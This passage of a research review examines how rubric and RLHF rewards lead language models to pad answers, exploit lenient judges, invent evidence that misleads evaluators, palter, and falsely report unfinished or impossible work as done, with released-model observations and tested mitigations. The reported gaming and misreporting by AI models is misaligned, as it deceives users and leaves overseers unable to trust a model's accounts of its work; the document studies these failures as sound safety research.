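Changing the rubric's weights produced some evidence against the compensation argument. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and deducted points for needless tests. If the policy had neglected critical criteria because they carried too little weight, these changes should have raised appropriateness, but it stayed at 25.3. Perhaps a factor of three was too small, or perhaps a policy can meet a "critical" criterion with a brief mention.

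To find out whether the training data was at fault, they trained the model to imitate answers that came with the rubric dataset, each chosen as the highest-scoring of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. So choosing answers by rubric score doesn't necessarily cause the damage. The comparison isn't clean, though, because a more capable model may have written those answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way also lost 12 points on a test of graduate-level science questions.

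GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a different developer, ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but gave much lower scores. The judges also compared pairs of whole answers without a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the untrained model's answer better than that of the model trained on the weighted sum in 66% of medical pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 94%.

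### Missing criteria or a bad sum

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal to criteria missing from the rubrics, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it mainly to summing the criteria. The second study's controls allow a rough comparison of the two explanations. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered 8.9 of those points. Keeping the sum but adding a criterion for answering the question, staying in scope and suiting the person asking recovered 8.2.

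The two explanations are about equally good by this measure. They seem to describe separate problems, because using ProRubric with the added criterion recovered 17.1 points, close to the sum of what each change recovered alone. About two fifths of the loss remained even with both changes.

The comparison has weaknesses on both sides. The added criterion asks for nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so it partly trains the policy for the test, which is why the researchers leave it out of their method. But ProRubric benefits from new content, because its failure clauses penalize faults that no original criterion mentioned, such as delaying urgent care. The single score for the whole checklist isn't a pure test of aggregation either, since the judge can mark an answer down for padding even if the checklist doesn't mention it. Word-for-word grouping is the cleanest evidence that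 the sum itself does harm.

Better verification addresses neither problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automated checkers, draws the same conclusion from Mahmoud and colleagues' runs.

Summing the scores for each criterion might cause fewer problems with a stronger policy. A policy can benefit from missing the decisive criterion and making up the points elsewhere when that criterion is hard and the others are easy, but a model that reliably recognizes an emergency would gain little by giving up those points. All the policies in these two studies had between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and for policies above 8 billion, neither study compared trained and untrained answers without a rubric. Larger models could still pad their answers, because extra material would earn them points too.

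### Better writing and disputed science

The damage also depends on the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate policies for science, everyday dialogue and writing. To compare the four subjects, it scored answers on the same four criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows how that score changed from the untrained model. It also shows how often each judge, without seeing a rubric, preferred the untrained model to the policy trained on the weighted sum, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

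| Subject | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0% | 1% |

On writing tasks, the weighted sum produced much better answers by every measure in the table. The researchers don't know why. Their edit test didn't predict it, because the writing rubrics rewarded unrequested material almost as much as the medical ones did. They suggest that the writing policy may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end. Readers also often welcome detail in a story or an essay, while a patient with an emergency needs the instruction first.

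In science, the judges disagree because they weigh completeness against length differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 comparisons. But when it judged the preferred answers on padding and repetition alone, it passed at most 1% of them, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers to the same questions. The trained answers covered more of what researchers would want to know but were much less focused. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra coverage worth the length and GPT-5.6-luna usually didn't, so whether training made the science answers worse overall depends on which judge a developer trusts.

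Science was also the mildest case for Mahmoud and colleagues, whose strong-verifier policy won 38% of comparisons in that subject. The rubrics differed as well as the subjects, so it is hard to say which matters. The science rubrics had about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while those for the other subjects had 27 to 32 positive criteria. A typical science criterion might ask for a full derivation, so the policy earned nothing by just naming an item. It had to add real substance to gain points, though it still added more than readers needed.

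### False claims and extra disclaimers

These policies did not become worse at including needed content, and completeness was the only quality that clearly improved in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run. Among the types of criteria, disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, improved the most, with the share met rising from 26% to 60%. A rubric that requires a warning can get a policy to write one, even though critics often fail to detect missing warnings.

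Outputs got worse in areas where the rubrics placed little or no weight. Only 3.6% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics went to criteria that required the verifier to check whether the content was true, and false claims increased. Almost nothing in those rubrics penalized irrelevant material, and relevance and conciseness fell. In the other study, no criterion covered burying the decision, and appropriateness fell sharply.

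The flaws that grow under a rubric need not be omissions or hard to detect. A false claim, for example, is a local flaw that a fact-checking critic could find, while a buried referral is non-local. By contrast, training against VeriScore, the fact checker in the previous section, reduced unsupported claims. Relevance suffered under both the rubric and VeriScore because neither reward measured it.

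Most of this is substitution, but some is exploitation, in cases where verifiers gave answers undeserved credit. Concentration is harder to see here because several kinds of flaws became more common.

### Research plans judged by experts

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, asked human experts whether rubric training had improved a policy's work, whereas the medical studies relied on model judges. They trained Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active at a time, to write research plans. A language model extracted research goals from published papers and wrote ten criteria for each goal. A frozen copy of the untrained policy graded the plans against these criteria.

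Goel and colleagues' reward already contained some of the safeguards that the medical rubrics lacked. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also followed all seven general guidelines, which covered vagueness, overlooked flaws and unnecessary cost. Plans grew much longer in early experiments, so the researchers penalized any plan above 750 words.

Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 research goals, with three experts on each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons. The trained model's plans averaged 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's.

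| Question to the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would probably lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which investigates the question more soundly? | 72.5% |
| Which makes it clearer what to do? | 43.7% |
| Which has fewer unnecessary steps and less complexity? | 36.4% |

These plans improved overall but developed a flaw similar to the padding in the medical answers. With a word limit in place, they gained extra steps instead of extra text. The grader's guidelines included checking for unnecessary cost and effort. During training, however, efficiency scores from the grader rose while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, fell. This is therefore more a case of exploiting a grader that couldn't judge efficiency than of a missing criterion.

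The policy's overall score from a frozen copy of itself kept rising, but after about 120 steps it began to diverge from the score Claude Sonnet 4 gave. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. They used Claude Sonnet 4's scores to choose a checkpoint from step 100, so the experts saw only plans from before the divergence.

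Model judges were an imperfect substitute for the experts. When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 voted on the same pairs of plans, their agreement with the experts' majority was 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is enough to detect an average improvement over many plans, but too little to rely on a verdict about a single plan. Goel and colleagues add that a developer training a frontier model would also need human experts to choose the checkpoint, because no stronger model would be available to do it.

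## Studies with human evaluators and observations of released models

Goel and colleagues asked specialists to judge plans in their own field. The people whose ratings developers use to train language models often have less time and expertise. Training on such ratings, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could make the flaws these raters overlook more common.

### Three minutes to check an answer

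*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a policy built on Llama-2-7B answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choices. In the other, a policy built on Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for difficult problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the dataset's tests for that problem, an average of 34.

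For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how their evaluators tested programs. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between evaluators.

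Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an output came from the policy before or after training.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Rise in approval |
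|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the reading policy and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs than on the untrained one's.

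The acceptance rates in the table cover only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong. On these questions, training replaced wrong answers with more convincing wrong answers. This is exploitation, because concentration alone would leave undetected flaws unchanged. Both versions of the reading policy invented evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and some of its arguments began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained version argued consistently and invented evidence that fit its answer.

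The programming result probably reflects both exploitation and concentration. A program counts as wrong whether it has one bug or five, so a policy that removes only the bugs that simple tests expose can write programs that are better but still wrong, with errors that are harder to find. In one pair of programs, the trained policy's program passed 44.7% of the dataset's tests, compared with 34.2% for the other program, and also passed all three tests that an evaluator wrote.

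But the trained policy also wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. In another pair, evaluators could tell from reading the untrained policy's program that it missed a condition. They struggled to follow the trained policy's program, which passed all three tests they wrote. But it passed only 32.6% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.1% for the untrained policy's program.

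As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. So the increase came mainly from what the reward measured, not from reinforcement learning in general.

### Stories cut to 482 tokens

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report serious problems in the reading experiment, which they discovered while trying to build on this work. They found that the code cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the policy. When they tested the shortened stories with GPT-4o, it classified about 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, with none of the story.

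The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In reruns of the original setup, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. With a reward model trained on general human preferences, the policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model and reasoning with the shortened stories, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, though perhaps not all of the original result.

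The original paper's first author told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the story from the reward model was intentional, because human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't read the whole story either. They reply that those judges had other information to help them, and that the original paper doesn't mention the choice.

Chandna and colleagues' criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, but it doesn't account for the human evaluators' verdicts. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage and still accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, but they found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

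The original reading experiment is best seen as a worst case, in which a policy can raise its reward only by sounding right. When a policy can also learn to be right, undetected errors may make up a larger share of its errors even as their number falls. In the corrected run, wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per 100. If evaluators had accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards, as they did with the Chatbot Arena reward, the number they accepted would have fallen from about 24 to 20. Nobody has measured the real acceptance rates for this run.

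### True statements about a bad product

Marking answers right or wrong can't reveal misleading emphasis. The closest evidence on framing comes from *Machine Bullshit*, in which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for four forms of "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for whether they are true.

| Form | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent language without substance | A car that combines "style, charm, and adventure" |
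| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids a firm claim | A product that "may" help in "some" cases |
| Paltering | True statements that give a false impression | Praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk |
| Unverified claims | Confident claims without evidence | A delivery system that greatly reduces delivery times |

Paltering is the closest match to the framing fault in the fever answer. It often depends on an omission. For example, the statement about the fund misleads only because it leaves out the risk.

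The main experiment used a simulated shop. An AI assistant had full or partial information about three products, while the shopper saw only their prices and had to ask about everything else. Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded the shopper's immediate satisfaction. After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating.

All four forms became more frequent. To estimate their harm, the researchers used a regression that related the quality of the shopper's decision to the forms present in the assistant's response. A negative number in the table means decisions were worse when that form was present and the other three were unchanged.

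| Form | Increase in frequency | Effect on decisions before training | Effect after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

It isn't clear whether the increases are percentage points or relative changes. Either way, paltering increased the most and became nearly twice as harmful when it occurred. Vague wording became more common but no longer caused measurable harm. In settings other than the shop, the increases were much smaller, from 7.9% to 9.9% on a set of advice scenarios and from 4.1% to 9.8% on political questions.

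The trained model also made many more plainly false claims. When its information showed that a product lacked the feature the shopper wanted, it claimed 67.9% of the time that the product had it, up from 11.8% before training. When it had no information about the feature, it did so 84.5% of the time, up from 20.9%. Anyone with the product table could have caught these local flaws, but the shopper didn't have the table. Whether a rater can detect a flaw therefore depends on what the rater can see as well as on the kind of flaw.

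The model seems to have kept much of its knowledge of the products while becoming less likely to report it. To measure this, Liang and colleagues estimated the probability $p$ that the model itself gave to a statement being true, using a multiple-choice question. They set $y$ to 1 if the model told the shopper that the statement was true and 0 if it said it was false, and defined

$$\text{Bullshit Index} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

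where $r$ is the correlation between the two. An honest model scores near 0 because its claims follow its beliefs. So does a consistent liar, whose claims are the reverse of its beliefs. A score near 1 means that its claims have little to do with what it believes. Training raised the index by 0.285.

Labelling the four forms is harder than checking a feature against a table. Liang and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to do the labelling and checked its labels in two studies with 1,200 and 300 people. Agreement among the people was low, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's labels matched the majority view in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed. The labels are therefore trustworthy for blatant examples and much less so for borderline ones. The disagreement also suggests that one rater's score would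 be an unreliable basis for penalizing misleading emphasis.

Liang and colleagues also tested released models and found that changing the prompt was enough to change these rates. Unverified claims increased by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the prompt told them to serve an institution's interests as well as the user's. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason before answering increased its paltering by 11.5%. A high rate in a released model is therefore weak evidence about how its developer trained it. Between 36% and 83% of the models' responses on political opinions contained weasel words, but some of this vagueness may be deliberate, because a developer may prefer a chatbot that doesn't take sides.

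### A program that still used the old code

Ryan Greenblatt describes newer released models in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), drawing mostly on long, difficult projects with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often skipped the harder parts of a task and then implied that the work was complete.

In one project, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can start one operation without waiting for another to finish, and to let users interrupt it. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but it left the program using the old ones and didn't add the interruptions. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for "backward compatibility". The old versions were still there,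 but the wording made unfinished work sound like a design choice, which is similar to paltering.

Another time, he had AI models build a dataset of questions that needed several steps of reasoning. In the first version, the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When he asked to see some data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and didn't mention the problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it pointed out the problem immediately. When he asked a model whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted that it hadn't.

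In these cases, the model could identify the flaw but didn't mention it unprompted. Greenblatt suspects that training on tasks that are hard to check rewarded models for not mentioning obvious failures. This would differ from the problem in the clinical-notes tests, where the judge seemed unable to find the omission. A critic could catch some of these flaws by asking directly about unfinished work.

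Greenblatt also used separate copies of the models as reviewers. They did reasonably well on simple work, but often missed cheating unless he told them which kind to look for. Even then, the first model's write-up sometimes persuaded them. Projects where a model had cheated achieved less but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress. If a developer used such ratings as a reward, training would encourage the cheating.

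Requiring Opus 4.5 to go through a checklist before finishing made its work more complete, especially when a reviewer checked the result, although the model still invented excuses such as a lack of time. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made performance worse overall because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. This resembles the padding that rubrics encourage, although the checklist was an instruction and not part of training.

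These are one user's observations, and Greenblatt says that his tasks are harder and less typical than most people's. He also can't always tell whether a model concealed a flaw or made a mistake. An AI company employee who replied to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong objected to the post's mood, but not to its specific claims. Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that, within a year, these problems will be greatly reduced on tasks about as hard for the models of that time as his tasks are for current ones. He thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on work that experts disagree about and that nobody can check quickly.

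### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Developers publish figures on a narrower kind of behaviour in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. One of Anthropic's tests gives a model coding tasks that it can't solve honestly and measures how often it tries to cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite Claude Opus 4.7's rate of 45% as evidence that current models make the kind of errors they worry about.

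All Things How, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and *Reward Hacking* summarize Anthropic's system cards, allowing a comparison with other Claude models.

| Model | Attempts to cheat by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

The default rate shows no clear trend. Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which would fit a test with 40 attempts per model. If so, Mythos Preview cheated in three fewer attempts than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The drop from 37.5% to 12.5% with an instruction not to cheat would be from 15 attempts to 5, which is less likely to be chance. Opus 4.7 may therefore be better than Opus 4.6 at obeying the instruction but no less inclined to cheat without it.

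The instruction doesn't always help. *Reward Hacking* reports that on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated 24.0% of the time by default and 31.6% with the instruction. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 13.3% to 3.8% with the instruction.

Bowkis and colleagues cite a different measure for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples. This can't be compared with Anthropic's 45%, because trying to cheat and lying about finishing can each happen without the other. It also can't show a trend, since it is a single figure.

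Other measures of honesty also give mixed results. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, Opus 4.7 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on questions based on made-up facts, but was more honest than Opus 4.6 when users or instructions pushed it to contradict its own assessment. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.7 on both.

All these models date from April 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic has released several since. The Claude Sonnet 5 system card, from June, rates the model's alignment risk as very low but higher than that of previous Sonnet models. The Claude Opus 5 system card, from July, says that the model's answers tend to be longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. Neither an overall risk rating nor an observation about one kind of conversation shows whether models leave out important weaknesses more or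 less often than before.

Impossible tasks are useful for testing because any claim of success must be false. A false claim of success is a local flaw, since a grader can check a claim like "all the tests pass" by running the tests. If a report leaves out a weakness, the grader has no such claim to check. False claims and omissions can occur in the same report. When Greenblatt asked a model to set up some new computers, the setup script printed error messages showing that it had failed, but the model said the task was done and didn't mention the errors.

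If a developer trained a model against false claims of success, the model could avoid the penalty by accurately listing what it had done and not mentioning what had failed. The rate of false claims would then fall even if readers were misled just as often.

### Harder work and unknown rewards

The behaviour of released models fits the idea that training favours flaws reviewers miss, but it can't establish the cause. Developers rarely disclose which critics they used in training or how much those critics contributed to the reward. A model might oversell its work because a critic rewarded overselling, because it learned the habit from human writing, or because it misjudged what it had done.

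A shift toward harder tasks can also raise the rate of hidden flaws, even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model leaves a serious weakness unmentioned in 5% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If hard tasks grow from a tenth of its work to half, the overall rate rises from 7.5% to 17.5%. Users tend to give better models harder work, so their impressions could get worse while the model stays the same or improves.

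Testing every model on the same tasks avoids this problem but can overstate progress. Greenblatt argues that overselling is most common near the limit of what a model can do. That limit moves as models improve, so a fixed test would become easier for each new model. Developers also try to improve their scores on the tests they publish, and he doubts that those gains fully carry over to other work.

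The flaws that matter most to the argument are the hardest to count. Greenblatt could report only the problems he eventually noticed, and a system card can include only the behaviour its tests detect. If a measured rate falls, the model may have become more honest, or its remaining flaws may have become harder to detect. To tell which, a developer would need to run the kind of paired training that McAleese and colleagues found too expensive, and have experts examine both models' work.

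## Changes to the training signal that were tested

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested several changes to rubric rewards in controlled training runs. Some make undeserved credit harder to exploit. Others reward qualities that the rubric underweights or omits, so that the policy gains less reward by sacrificing them.

### Dropping half the criteria

With a fixed rubric, a trick that raises the reward once can raise it at every training step. Yang and colleagues give the example of a policy that opens each answer with a bulleted summary, which meets the criterion "well-organized" whatever the answer contains. Their method, Rubric Dropout, leaves a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so no single trick is rewarded every time. GRPO compares the sixteen answers to a prompt with one another, so all sixteen are scored on the same remaining criteria.

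Suppose an answer's weighted score is $u$ points above its group's average, and each criterion drops out with probability $f$. The lead that remains, $\tilde{u}$, has

$$E[\tilde{u}] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\tilde{u}) = f(1-f)\sum_k (w_k\delta_k)^2$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is how far the answer is above the group's average on it. Take two answers that each lead by 4 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of four criteria worth 1 point each. When half the criteria drop out, both leads average 2 points. But the lead that depends on one criterion is always either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the broader lead has a standard deviation of 1. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that satisfy only one criterion, though they call this an intuition and not an established mechanism.

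On average, dropout shrinks every lead in score by the same proportion, so a quality that no criterion mentions still adds nothing to the score. Dropout therefore addresses exploitation but not substitution caused by gaps in the rubric.

Yang and colleagues tested their policies on medical and science questions that were not in the training data and had different criteria. GPT-4o-mini gave the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, gave the reference judgement. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for a policy with 8 billion parameters. A criterion counts as wrongly credited if GPT-4o-mini marked it as met and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not.

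| Measure | Full rubric | Half the criteria dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, reference score | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, criteria wrongly credited | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Science, reference score | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Science, criteria wrongly credited | 37.3% | 29.5% |

The training reward was about the same with and without dropout, so dropout did not help just by slowing the policy's learning. It reduced the decline in the reference score but didn't stop it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points under the full rubric.

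Nearly all of these results come from single training runs, and the one repeat did not reproduce the gain. For a 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, dropping half the criteria raised the reference score from 23.2 to 26.2 in one run, but a second run reached only 23.1. A separate team, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), provides better support in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*. They retested dropout on the same model with a different training judge and found gains of 1.3 to 4.2 points on four benchmarks.

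Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of dropping out, all three drop out together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similarly worded criteria and drops each group as a unit. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points above ordinary dropout in six comparisons. The largest gain is doubtful because it was measured against the poor repeat run of ordinary dropout, and the earlier run scored higher than both Block Dropout runs.

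### A separate contest for each quality

Adding a criterion to a rubric doesn't guarantee that training will improve the quality it describes. Xia and colleagues grouped the criteria in a set of chat rubrics under five qualities: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. They tracked each quality during ordinary rubric training and found that communication style stayed flat while the total score kept rising.

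Scores on different qualities tend to move together, so Xia and colleagues also statistically removed what each quality's score shared with the others. The remaining scores for factual reliability and communication style fell. That adjustment depends on the order in which the qualities enter the calculation, but a simpler check supports the result, since scores on the conciseness criteria fell steadily throughout training. The rubric penalized long-windedness, but the policy gained more from listing extra content than it lost, so it substituted one quality that the critic checks for another.

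Their remedy has answers compete separately on each quality. If $r_{i,d}$ is the score of answer $i$ on quality $d$, the method subtracts the group's mean for that quality, divides by the group's standard deviation, and averages the results over the $D$ qualities in the rubric:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{r_{i,d} - \mu_d}{\sigma_d}$$

Consider an invented rubric with nine criteria about content and one about conciseness, all with equal weights, and a group of four answers.

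| Answer | Content criteria met | Concise? | Ordinary score | Score from separate contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | No | 0.9 | 0.42 |
| B | 7 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.87 |
| C | 7 | No | 0.7 | −0.29 |
| D | 5 | No | 0.5 | −1.00 |

The long, complete answer A ranks first on the ordinary score. With separate contests, B ranks first because conciseness counts as much as all nine content criteria together. That could be too much weight for conciseness, since equal weights give a trivial quality the same influence as an essential one.

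When Xia and colleagues averaged the five raw scores without dividing by the standard deviation, the policy did worse than with the ordinary rubric, probably because the qualities with the widest range of scores dominated the average. The table shows their main results for the 4-billion-parameter policy, again averaged over steps 400 to 600. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult chat requests on which a model judge compares whole answers, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers.

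| Test | Untrained | Ordinary rubric | Half the criteria dropped | Separate contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

In medicine, the method did no better than dropout, and Xia and colleagues point out that the medical rubrics already spread their weight more evenly. Answers also still grew longer with the method. On Arena-Hard, their average length increased by 37% between steps 400 and 600, almost the same as the 38% under the ordinary rubric, although they were shorter than the ordinary rubric's answers throughout.

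### A judge of the whole answer

Separate contests protect only the qualities that a rubric mentions, and a single rubric in these datasets covered between two and five of them. To fill the gaps, Xia and colleagues added a reward model that scores whole answers and had learned from preferences between them. Part of its score repeats what the rubric already measures. They therefore subtracted the part that the rubric scores could predict and treated the remainder as one more quality:

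$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p - \hat{p}}{\tau}$$

Here $p$ is the preference score, $\hat{p}$ is the best linear prediction of it from the rubric scores, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of $p - \hat{p}$. The tests covered only chat.

| Reward | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 67.4 |
| Preference score alone | 77.1 |
| Rubric plus preference score | 78.1 |
| Separate contests plus remainder of preference score | 79.6 |

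Most of the improvement came from the preference model. Without any rubric, it beat the ordinary rubric by 9.7 points, and the full method added another 2.5. However, the test suits this kind of reward because Arena-Hard also has a model choose the better of two whole answers. The reward model and the Arena-Hard judge may share biases that lead them to favor the same answers.

The remainder also contains the preference model's mistakes. If the rubric scores explain three quarters of the variance in the preference score, and that score has a standard deviation of 1, then $\tau$ is 0.5. Dividing the remainder by $\tau$ doubles these mistakes along with the contribution of qualities that the rubric missed.

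A judge that rates whole answers could in principle penalize a bad plan or a misleading emphasis, but a policy trained on its ratings can also raise its score by learning the judge's biases. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained one policy only on a model's rating of each whole answer. Its win rate rose from 30.0% to 42.2% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers with those of a fixed system. Its length-corrected win rate fell from 28.2% to 26.9%, so the apparent improvement seems to have come from writing more.

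### Credit for a question the model never asked

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for cases where the judge marks a criterion as met although the answer lacks what the criterion requires. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric gives credit for asking where the patient lives, but a reply that only says guidelines differ between regions also gets the credit.

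One test measured how strongly credit depends on content. GPT-5.5 edited 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion, deleting everything that criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting generic statements did. Fox and colleagues had found a similar weakness in judges of clinical notes, but here it affects a reward used to train policies.

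MetaRubric has the judge give three ratings for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there (coverage), and whether evidence supports it. The lowest rating becomes the score for that criterion. For example, the criterion might be "states when to seek urgent care", and an answer about fever might say that parents should always take a fever seriously. A lenient judge might give 0.9 for satisfaction and 0.9 for support. But coverage should be 0 because the answer names no age, temperature or symptom, so the score for the criterion would also be 0.

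One judge gives all three ratings, so the check works only if the judge detects the gap when asked about it directly. Fan and Yoon therefore added a second check that doesn't use the judge. A small model reads only the policy's answer, then answers multiple-choice questions about facts from the reference answer. If the policy leaves out a fact, the small model will probably get the question about it wrong. This rewards the policy for including particular facts, but only those in the reference material.

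MetaRubric also revises the rubric after each stage of training. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails and rewrites vague criteria, so "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location". A revision takes effect only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges and a separate review confirms that the meaning hasn't changed. These checks prevent the policy's habits from changing what the rubric requires. They also mean that revision can close loopholes but can't add a requirement that the original rubric lacked.

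The table shows the accuracy part of the score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. Dr. GRPO is a variant of the training algorithm that lacks MetaRubric's changes.

| Policy | Untrained | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8.8 | 10.6 | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.2 | 7.2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-e2b | 11.2 | 13.1 | 14.9 | 15.7 |

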